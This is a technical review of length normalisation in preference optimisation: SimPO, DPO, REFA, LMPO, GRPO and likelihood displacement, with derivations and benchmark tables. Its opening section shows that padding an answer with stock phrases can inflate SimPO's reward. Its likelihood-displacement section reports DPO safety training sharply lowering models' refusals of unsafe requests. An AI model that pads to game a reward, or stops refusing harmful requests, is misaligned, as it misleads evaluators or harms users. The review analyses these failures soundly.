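Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO. On Mistral 7B Base, where the preference data has a strong length bias, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 21.0%. On Mistral 7B Instruct, where chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. The settings also differ in their starting models and labellers, but the results fit the idea that dividing by length helps mainly when the labels favour longer responses.

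### Padding and token weights

Adding tokens never raises a sum of log-probabilities, but it can raise an average. If an answer of 50 tokens has an average log-probability of −1.5, appending 50 tokens of stock phrases with an average of −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.8. With $\beta=2$, SimPO's reward rises from −3.0 to −1.6, though the answer contains nothing new. This gain of 1.4 is almost as large as the margin of 1.6 used for Mistral Base. Any addition that is more predictable on average than the text before it raises the reward.

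The scoring formula therefore favours padding, but training doesn't necessarily teach it. Suppose a pair consists of this answer with and without the stock phrases. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the score ranks wrongly, so with $\gamma=1.6$ the pair has a weight of 0.95 if the padded version is rejected and 0.55 if it is chosen. If labellers chose the padded version in half of such pairs, the first update would teach the policy to disfavour it. The first update would favour padding only if they chose it in more than 63% of them. Labels could be that biased, but the division by itself works against padding in training.

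Dividing by length also changes how much each token counts. With SimPO, each token in a 50-token response receives ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token response. *TAB-PO* (2026) makes the case for normalisation in structured generation, where a model extracts records from a text. Without it, examples with many records would dominate training because they have more tokens, even if their decisions were no harder.

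The end token gets the same weight as every other token in its response. Suppose a pair has responses of 50 and 500 tokens, and $\beta=2$. If the short response is chosen, training raises the probability of stopping after 50 tokens with a coefficient of 0.04 (times the pair's weight) and lowers the probability of stopping after 500 with a coefficient of 0.004. If the long response is chosen, the signs swap. Either way, the pair trains the policy much more strongly on whether to stop early than on whether to stop late. DPO would give both end tokens the same coefficient.

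If short responses are chosen as often as they are rejected, the strong updates to the probability of early end tokens roughly cancel. But the chosen response is usually the longer one in some datasets, and training on these mostly makes early stopping less likely, so the policy should write longer answers despite the division by length.

### The truncation argument

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, predict a different result. They argue that length-normalised training teaches a model to cut its bad answers short when it should learn what is wrong with them. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after a conjecture named Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion. If $u(y)$ is the average *negative* log-probability per token, which they treat as the model's uncertainty about a response, the argument runs as follows:

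1. Longer coherent text has lower average uncertainty, because the later tokens are easier to predict once the text has settled on a direction.
2. The loss falls when the average uncertainty of a rejected response rises.
3. Shortening a rejected response therefore lowers the loss.

In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial |y_l|}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial u(y_l)}\cdot\frac{\partial u(y_l)}{\partial |y_l|}>0$$

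since both factors on the right are negative.

Truncating a rejected response can lower the loss. In the worked pair from the first section, the rejected response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and the loss is 1.46. Suppose its first 50 tokens average −1.5 and the last 50, which are easier to predict, average −0.9. Keeping only the first 50 lowers the average to −1.5 and the loss to 1.04.

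Gupta and colleagues conjecture only that uncertainty falls with length for at least some responses, but the conclusion needs this to be true of rejected responses in general. They also say that the conjecture may fail for incoherent text, adversarial prompts or unfamiliar domains, and some rejected responses are incoherent.

Their evidence for the conjecture is a plot of UltraFeedback responses, scored by the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in which average uncertainty declines with length for both models. Meng and colleagues also measured a positive correlation between average log-probability and length, which is consistent with this trend, though the correlation is modest at 0.34 for SimPO. The first premise is therefore plausible as a trend across different responses, but the argument is about shortening the same response. Long responses may be more predictable because they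 contain more lists and repeated terms, in which case cutting one short might not change its average uncertainty much.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

In offline training, the rejected responses are fixed texts. An update changes the probabilities that the policy gives to their tokens but can't change their length, so the derivative with respect to $|y_l|$ describes a change that training never makes.

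The update also pushes down the probability of the rejected response's end token, as strongly as it does for each of the other 99 tokens. This makes the policy less likely to stop at that point, which is the opposite of truncation.

The first premise applies to chosen responses too. If longer text has lower average uncertainty, lengthening the chosen response lowers the loss. The same policy writes all the answers, and it has no labels when it generates them. It could not shorten only the bad ones unless it could already distinguish good answers from bad to some extent.

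Preference training can cause early stopping in a more realistic way, by lowering the probability of a rejected response's tokens. Next-token probabilities add to one, so this raises the probability of the alternatives at each position, and after a complete sentence the end token is often one of the likelier alternatives. Training on the chosen response has the opposite effect, because raising the probability of its next token leaves less for the end token. The preference pairs determine which effect is larger. This mechanism doesn't require uncertainty to fall with length, and it would also occur under DPO.

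*REFA* uses the same kind of reasoning in an appendix to argue that normalisation is necessary, because without it a model could raise the probability of a preferred response simply by making it very short. By that logic, policies trained on summed log-probabilities should write short answers. Most write longer ones, as SimPO did without normalisation. The assumption that training can adjust response length directly therefore gives the wrong prediction in the case with the most evidence.

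Even in on-policy training, where the policy writes new responses each round and their lengths can change, an update gets no credit for making rejected responses shorter in later rounds. The sampled responses are fixed within each round, and the gradient doesn't account for how an update will affect the next round's samples.

Early stopping could still build up over several rounds if it became slightly more common by chance and the labels then favoured it. This seems unlikely with a competent labeller, since the judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones. If the reward model behaves similarly, most truncated answers would be labelled as rejected, and because they are short, training would push down the probability of their end tokens especially strongly. On-policy rounds should therefore correct truncation more than they encourage it, unless the reward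 model favours short answers, in which case the labels would be the cause.

Gupta and colleagues expect the problem to be most apparent when responses differ greatly in length, as they do in offline data, and they don't claim that it is worst on-policy either. The penalty strength that worked best was 0.00001 for the Instruct models, which trained on sampled responses, and two to five times higher for the Base models.

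They also give a reason for short answers that doesn't involve normalisation. People write concisely to save time, so training data contains many short texts, and a model may learn to treat short answers as normal. This may be true of some data, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's motivation, which is that chosen responses tend to be longer.

### How long SimPO's answers are

If SimPO taught models to cut many answers short, one might expect average length to fall. The table gives the average lengths Meng and colleagues measured before preference training and after training with DPO or SimPO. Lengths are comparable only within a benchmark.

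| Model | AlpacaEval 2, before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard, before | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | 521 | 628 | 699 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | 486 | 518 | 539 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | 437 | 563 | 704 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | 596 | 528 | 504 |

SimPO lengthened answers in six of the eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, answers grew by 104% for Mistral Base, which had length-biased data, and by 31% for Mistral Instruct, which had more balanced data. This fits the idea that the labels determine whether answers get longer or shorter, and that dividing by length doesn't prevent the change. However, the Base model also started with much shorter answers, so it had more room to lengthen them.

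The exception is Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers SimPO shortened by 5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15% on Arena-Hard. DPO, which doesn't divide by length, shortened them too, by 2% and 11%. SimPO raised this model's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, which would be surprising if many of its answers broke off early.

Dividing by length may still shorten answers relative to DPO in some settings. When ArmoRM labelled the pairs for the same Llama model, DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 had an average length of 2,000 and SimPO's 1,777. SimPO also had the higher length-controlled win rate, so its shorter answers probably had less padding rather than missing content.

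Average lengths can't fully rule out the truncation argument, because a policy could shorten its worst answers while lengthening the rest. A direct test would measure how likely the policy is to stop partway through held-out rejected responses, before and after training, or count its unfinished answers. Gupta and colleagues report neither, and their plot of answer lengths compares only trained models. They describe SimPO's answers as potentially terse and REFA's as more balanced, but an answer can be shorter than another method's and still be complete.

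Two sample comparisons in the appendix of *REFA* are weak evidence against the idea that the SimPO model truncates its responses. In one, a user asks for help with an email inviting friends to dinner. The SimPO model writes a complete invitation and signs off. The REFA model signs off, adds another line, signs off again, suggests including a GIF or an emoji, and then advises the user to adjust the tone.

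### The end-token penalty

REFA's remedy is a penalty on ending a response early. For each response $y$, it adds

$$\lambda\,P_\theta(\text{end token after } y)\,\max(0,\ T-|y|)$$

to the loss, where $T$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. The penalty applies to preferred and rejected responses alike. For rejected ones, it pushes the end token in the direction that the preference loss already does. Its main new effect is on short *preferred* responses, where the preference loss encourages stopping and the penalty discourages it.

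The penalty can outweigh the preference loss. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens, the longest response has 600, and the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.9. With the Mistral Base setting of $\lambda=0.00005$, the penalty lowers the end token's log-probability with a strength of $0.00005\times0.9\times500\approx0.023$. The preference loss, with $\beta=3$ and a weight of one half, raises it with a strength of only 0.015. Training would therefore make the policy less likely to stop where a good short answer stopped.

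On Mistral Base, answers became longer as Gupta and colleagues increased $\lambda$. Moderate values gave the best trade-off between length and win rate, including the length-controlled win rate. These results are good evidence that the end token controls length and that this model did better with somewhat longer answers. They aren't evidence that dividing by length had caused early stopping, because a penalty on stopping would lengthen almost any policy's answers.

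A second penalty does the reverse by raising the probability of the end token where each training response ends. Gupta and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with responses sampled in an online setting. As the penalty grew, answers became shorter, but the length-controlled win rate rose until the penalty strength reached about 0.1, then declined. If the model had been stopping too early, making it stop even earlier should have lowered the win rate from the start.

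A third version discourages stopping before a fixed token budget, set between 128 and 512, and encourages it afterwards. Average lengths moved towards each budget, but enforcing the budget strictly made the answers worse. Since some questions need far more text than others, a single budget cuts some answers short and makes others too long.

REFA's benchmark results are harder to interpret than these experiments, because the method changes much more than the end token. Its main version, REFA-Dynamic, compares all the responses to a prompt that score above average with all the others, rather than using single pairs, and gives the others extra weight. Another version, W-REFA, also uses the size of each response's reward. On Mistral Base, the length-controlled win rates were 21.5% for SimPO, 22.8% for REFA-Dynamic and 24.6% for W-REFA. REFA-InfoNCA, which has a different preference loss but the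 same penalty strength, reached only 20.4%, so the penalty isn't enough by itself to beat SimPO.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the labels differ as well. REFA-Dynamic scored 49.7% and SimPO 44.7%, but REFA's labels came from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward, while the SimPO result used PairRM. With labels from ArmoRM, SimPO had already reached 53.7%, which is higher than REFA's result after one round of training and slightly higher than its 52.2% after three. The only results that isolate the penalty are those in which Gupta and colleagues changed its strength and kept everything else the same.

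### Leaving the end token out

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta's developers trained Llama 3 with DPO, they masked formatting tokens, including headers and end tokens, in both the preferred and rejected responses. When these tokens counted towards the loss, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers suspected this happened because both responses contain the same special tokens, so training pushes the probability of those tokens up and down at once.

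Their observation concerns DPO, whose reward isn't an average, so it suggests that preference training can cause abrupt endings without any division by length. Masking is a more neutral remedy than REFA's penalty because it doesn't favour longer answers.

*InSPO* (2025) suggests a similar, optional step for length-normalised training, which leaves the end token out of both the sum and the token count when two responses have different truncation patterns. This matters for responses that hit a length limit during data collection, because they have no natural ending to learn from. Masking the end token stops the loss from acting on it directly, but raising or lowering the probability of any other token still changes how much probability is left for the end token at that position.

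### A margin that depends on length

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from the opposite worry, that policies still write too much. Their method, LMPO, keeps SimPO's average log-probabilities but replaces the fixed margin with one that varies between pairs:

$$m=(1-p_w)\big(1-(p_w-p_l)^5\big),\qquad p=\exp\!\Big(\bar s\cdot\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\Big)$$

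Here $\bar s$ is a response's average log-probability, and the fraction compares the pair's mean length with the response's own length. The loss standardises $m$ over the course of training, then subtracts a multiple of the result from the reward gap.

Suppose two responses have the same average, −1.0, and are 200 and 100 tokens long. The margin $m$ is 0.53 if the longer response is the chosen one and 0.78 if the shorter one is. A larger margin gives a pair more weight, so LMPO learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. R-DPO's length term works in the same direction. In this example, the fifth power changes the margin by only about 0.001.

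Li and colleagues compared LMPO with SimPO on the same four models. They retrained SimPO for the Mistral models, so its figures differ slightly from the original ones.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | LMPO | Length on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | LMPO | Length on Arena-Hard, SimPO | LMPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 17.7% | 20.9% | 1,803 | 1,351 | 709 | 458 |
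| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29.7% | 29.8% | 2,350 | 1,881 | 572 | 485 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 21.6% | 21.3% | 1,818 | 1,601 | 877 | 1,114 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.9% | 43.7% | 1,788 | 1,791 | 502 | 477 |

On AlpacaEval 2, LMPO's answers were 12% to 25% shorter than SimPO's for three models and the same length for the fourth. Length-controlled win rates stayed the same or rose. SimPO's answers therefore seem to have contained text that the models could drop with little loss of quality, which is hard to reconcile with a tendency to stop too soon. Raw win rates fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points for the three models with shorter answers, so either the judge rewards length or some of the lost text was useful. LMPO also doesn't control length reliably, since the Llama 3 Base model's answers grew by 27% on Arena-Hard.

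### The same division in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, also divides by response length. For each question, it samples a group of answers and scores them, usually by checking whether the final result is correct. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Each answer's update is averaged over its tokens, which is where GRPO divides by length.

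Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length leads the policy to favour brevity in correct answers, because each token of a short one gets a stronger push up. It also weakens the push down on each token of a long wrong answer, so training suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token has a coefficient of −0.02 in a wrong 50-token answer and −0.002 in a wrong 500-token answer.

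The GRPO analysis implies longer bad responses and shorter good ones, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues' premises imply in the truncation argument. The GRPO analysis is also better grounded, because it tracks how training changes the probabilities of tokens that the policy has just sampled and will soon sample again. SimPO also weights each token by one over the response's length, so if this distorts length at all, it more likely does so by correcting long bad responses too weakly.

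Liu and colleagues removed the division by both length and standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO. It stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training while keeping reasoning performance. Their explanation also applies to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an older reinforcement learning method), because all the popular open-source implementations they examined divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so the division is harmless.

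Later work supports the direction of the bias but disagrees about its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training with a simpler method on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone, as the analysis predicts. In a small sample of 100 school maths problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew only slightly, from 281 tokens at an early GRPO checkpoint to 295 at a later one, while correct answers stayed at 212.

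*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, and found the same pattern with ordinary GRPO and with the version that removes the length bias. Each SimPO pair also contains one chosen and one rejected response with equal total weight, so the effect may be small there too, but no one seems to have measured it for preference pairs.

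Several reinforcement learning methods now omit the division by length, and Wang and colleagues list seven besides Dr. GRPO. Omitting it from SimPO would bring back the bias of the summed score, because SimPO's reward is the average log-probability itself. In GRPO the reward comes from outside the policy, so the division changes only how strongly the reward affects each token's update.

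## The target margin and falling probabilities

SimPO's reward is the policy's average log-probability multiplied by β, so its target margin γ translates directly into token probabilities. The reward gap on a pair equals γ when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β. Meng and colleagues tuned γ and β separately for each of their four models, and the resulting per-token margins, γ/β, differ by a factor of almost seven.

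| Model | β | γ | Gap per token (γ/β) | Ratio of mean token probabilities | Total gap for two 300-token responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 240 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 150 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 168 |

A total gap of 240 means that the policy assigns the chosen response $e^{240}$, or about $10^{104}$, times the probability of the rejected one. The search covered six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6, and the two Mistral models used the largest and the smallest. Findings about the margin in one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

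Because the margin is soft, a pair keeps some weight in training after the gap between its two rewards reaches γ. With γ = 1.6, the weight is 0.83 when the rewards are equal, 0.50 when the gap is γ, 0.17 when it is 2γ and 0.04 when it is 3γ.

### Different routes to the same gap

If both responses start with an average log-probability of −1.0, the loss under the Mistral Base settings is 1.78. Each of three changes lowers it to 0.69.

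| Change | Chosen average | Rejected average | Mean token probability, chosen | Mean token probability, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen rises by 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Rejected falls by 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Chosen falls by 0.5, rejected by 1.3 | −1.5 | −2.3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Only the first change makes the chosen response more probable, and the third makes it much less probable.

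The chosen response can also rise only so far, because an average log-probability can't exceed zero. If both responses started at −0.6, raising the chosen one alone could produce a gap of at most 0.6, so a gap of 0.8 would require the rejected one to fall by at least 0.2. The rejected average has no lower limit, and as the gap widens, more and more of it must come from the rejected response.

A few tokens can produce the whole gap. If the log-probabilities of ten tokens in a 100-token rejected response each fall by 8 and the other 90 stay the same, the total falls by 80 and the average by 0.8. A fall of 8 divides a token's probability by about 3,000. This is a good outcome if the ten tokens contain the mistake that made the response worse, but the loss is just as low if they are list markers or a stock opening phrase. Chosen responses have less room for large changes in a few tokens, because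 a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 in log-probability.

### Larger margins and worse answers

Meng and colleagues varied γ on Mistral Base and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. Accuracy kept rising with γ, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Beyond some point, raising γ made the policy worse at writing its own answers even as it ranked existing ones more accurately.

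Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses and spread their rewards over a wider range. This happened both while the win rate rose and after it began to fall, so a lower probability for chosen responses is not a reliable sign of worse answers.

Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping probabilities well calibrated, but they leave it to future work. In the earlier example with two features, adding a margin of 1.6 to the loss would exaggerate both preferences, including the shortcut of favouring length. Length's final contribution to the reward gap would rise from 0.62 to 0.94, and quality's from 1.10 to 2.19. For two equally good answers, the longer one's predicted chance of winning would rise from 65% to 72%.

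In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a generalised version of SimPO and instruction-tuned Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The win rate again rose and then fell, and answers became longer as γ grew. They attribute this to γ coming to dominate the length-normalised terms in the loss, but that doesn't explain why answers get longer rather than shorter. Perhaps a larger margin keeps giving weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. If the chosen response is usually the longer one, training on them would continue to reinforce a preference for length.

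Setting the target margin γ to zero hurt the Mistral Base model much more than the Instruct model, whose margin was already small. Base's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% and its Arena-Hard win rate from 16.6% to 11.7%. Instruct's fell from 32.1% to 30.9% and from 21.0% to 20.5%. The margin therefore accounts for about a third of SimPO's length-controlled gain over the starting model for Base and less than a tenth for Instruct. Both models still beat DPO without the margin.

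### Lower scores in school maths

SimPO's gains in chat came with losses on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. The table gives accuracy before preference training and after four of the methods that Meng and colleagues compared: CPO, ORPO, DPO and SimPO. Only CPO and ORPO have imitation terms.

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
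| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 67.4% | 64.6% |

The size of the margin doesn't explain these losses. SimPO lowered Mistral Base's score by 5.9 points with the largest margin and Mistral Instruct's by 5.2 points with the smallest. DPO has no target margin, yet it lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score slightly more than SimPO did. The models also didn't get worse at everything. SimPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 67.1% to 65.6%, and raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 51.7% to 60.7%.

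Meng and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the cause could be the training data, the hyperparameters, or a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and evaluation. They also suggest that training may widen the gap without making correct solutions more probable. This could matter especially in maths, where changing one token can make a correct solution wrong, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. They think ORPO kept its maths performance largely because its imitation term directly raises the probability of chosen responses.

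The imitation explanation fits most of the results. Models trained with CPO and ORPO never lost more than 4.1 points on maths and sometimes gained. But RRHF also has an imitation term, and Mistral Base fell from 28.1% to 4.8% after RRHF training. CPO and ORPO also improved chat much less than SimPO. On Llama 3 Instruct, their length-controlled win rates were 28.9% and 28.5%, compared with 26.0% before training and 44.7% for SimPO. They may have preserved maths partly because they changed the model less.

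### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often makes chosen responses less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They defined it as a drop in the average log-probability of the dataset's chosen responses while the preference loss also falls during training. Other responses must then gain probability. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones and catastrophic if they are much worse.

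The probability of the preferred response can fall even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained small models with DPO on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained, so the displacement was mostly harmless.

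Probabilities can fall because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a fixed-length vector, its unembedding, which the model multiplies by a hidden state representing the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's score more than the chosen token's.

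In an invented example, "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, −1). Moving the hidden state in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score of "Yes". If "Never" was already improbable, "No" loses probability to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found a more serious case when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as better. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on held-out prompts, even though the labels had favoured the refusal in every pair that contained one refusal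 and one harmful answer.

To find the pairs responsible, they defined a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_{i}h_{y_{w,<i}},\ \sum_{j}h_{y_{l,<j}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{i}h_{y_{w,<i}}\Big\|^2$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state for the prompt and the preceding tokens of a response. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of chosen responses, and on low-scoring subsets that probability rose. The number of tokens that two texts differ by, a simpler measure that earlier work had suggested, didn't predict the fall. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an imitation term prevented it too, but raised refusal rates less.

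Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response. The score sums over tokens, so a long rejected response adds more to the first term. Length can therefore affect which chosen responses lose probability under DPO, even when the labels are unrelated to length.

The experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment* used DPO and its squared-loss variant IPO, but not SimPO. Razin and colleagues note that preference training has often worked for general instruction following, so displacement there may often be benign.

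Two later papers extend the result for DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses became much less probable on test pairs, so the fall isn't confined to the training examples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small training step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to the true probability that the response wins its comparisons minus the probability implied by the policy's rewards. A response that usually wins can therefore lose probability if the policy already overestimates how often it wins.

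### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition for when both probabilities fall. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two summed log-probabilities. After one small step of DPO on a pair,

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

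where $C$ is positive and includes the learning rate and the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when changes that make one response more probable also do so for the other. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The gap widens although both fall. With the two norms swapped, both would rise, which could be dangerous if the rejected response were unsafe.

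SimPO divides each gradient by the response's length, so the chosen response gains probability if

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

If the rejected response in the example is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the right-hand side is 6 and the chosen response becomes more probable, while the rejected response still becomes less probable. Length normalisation can therefore prevent displacement when a long rejected response would otherwise dominate the update.

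The margin γ doesn't appear in the condition, so it doesn't affect whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls on a given step. It changes the pair's weight, and so the size of the step. The lower probabilities that Meng and colleagues saw with larger margins must therefore come from further training on the same pairs or from interactions between pairs.

When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SimPO on the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on evaluation data, despite length normalisation. CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF made chosen responses more probable, as one would expect from their imitation terms.

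For one-token answers, Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO makes the chosen token more probable, but Razin and colleagues saw its probability collapse. The proof assumes that the hidden state is fixed, that only the output layer is trained, and that the model starts with equal probabilities over a set of tokens. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training could also change the hidden state, and the vector example shows how that can move probability to a third token.

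Shared wording makes the problem worse for longer answers. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ by one token in the middle. In their simplified model, a DPO step leaves the tokens before the difference unchanged and makes the chosen response's differing token more probable. The step also makes the chosen response's later tokens less probable, because the rejected response contains the same tokens in nearly the same context and training lowers their probability there.

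They tested this with GPT-2 small, using answers that named the sentiment of a tweet. Chosen answers became more probable when they were only the sentiment word, but less probable when the chosen and rejected answers continued with the same words. Longer continuations led to larger falls. This supports the maths explanation for pairs such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 followed by the same text. Whether the explanation applies to SimPO's Instruct pairs is less clear, because Meng and colleagues sampled those responses separately and they need not be near copies.

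### A penalty on the pair's total

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to prevent the joint fall with a penalty that can be added to DPO or SimPO. If $\bar p=e^{\bar s}$ is the geometric mean token probability of a response, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar p_\theta(y_w)+\bar p_\theta(y_l)}{\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

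The penalty is zero when the two means have the same sum as before training. For the three routes in the earlier table, it would be 0.23λ if only the chosen response rose, 0.10λ if only the rejected one fell, and 0.68λ if both fell. To produce the same gap with no penalty, the chosen average would have to rise by 0.32 and the rejected one fall by 0.48. The penalty therefore distinguishes routes that have the same SimPO loss. The best values of λ were between 0.025 and 0.1, so its effect is mild.

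The penalty is better understood as a limit on how far a pair's average probabilities can move together. Im and colleagues motivate it by the need to keep probabilities normalised, because preference losses drop the constant $Z(x)$. But a language model's output probabilities always add to one, and the penalty uses per-token means, which can add to more than one. The penalty also brings back the reference model, so SimPO with this penalty is no longer reference-free, although for fixed pairs one could compute the reference values once before training.

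They trained three models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. N-DPO adds the penalty and length normalisation to DPO, and N-SimPO adds the penalty to SimPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in points in the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
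| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7%, −2.8 | 25.5%, −1.0 | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.1%, −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7%, −3.3 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 25.5%, +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0%, −1.6 | 9.9%, +0.7 | 5.2%, −0.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. For SimPO, the penalty made little difference on Mistral, raised benchmark scores but lowered the win rate on Llama, and lowered benchmark scores but raised the win rate on OLMo. These results are weaker than the paper's claim of better trade-offs for both methods.

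The SimPO comparisons also changed settings other than the penalty. In Im and colleagues' version of the loss, γ is itself the gap per token. It was 0.8 for SimPO and 2.0 for N-SimPO on Llama, and 0.4 and 1.6 on OLMo. N-SimPO also had about three times the learning rate on both models. Larger updates could explain much of what happened on OLMo, where answers improved and benchmark scores fell. The settings were most similar on Mistral, where the results hardly differed.

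In an ablation that tested the penalty separately from length normalisation, adding it to length-normalised DPO (N-DPO) raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. But the N-DPO scores in this ablation differ from those in the main results by up to 4.4 points, which is more than any of these gains.

### A few tokens with large falls

Im and colleagues also measured how much each token's log-probability changed. With DPO on Llama, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. This resembles the earlier example where a few tokens account for the whole gap.

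For Mistral and OLMo, they classed tokens with unusually large falls as outliers, which made up at most about 5% of all tokens. Their counts and means imply that outliers account for 68% of the net fall in log-probability after DPO on Mistral and 51% after SimPO. Some concentration is inevitable because they selected the tokens that fell most. If the changes followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the lowest 5% of tokens would still account for about 41% of the net fall after DPO and 33% after SimPO. The actual falls are more concentrated than that, but the difference is smaller than the raw shares suggest.

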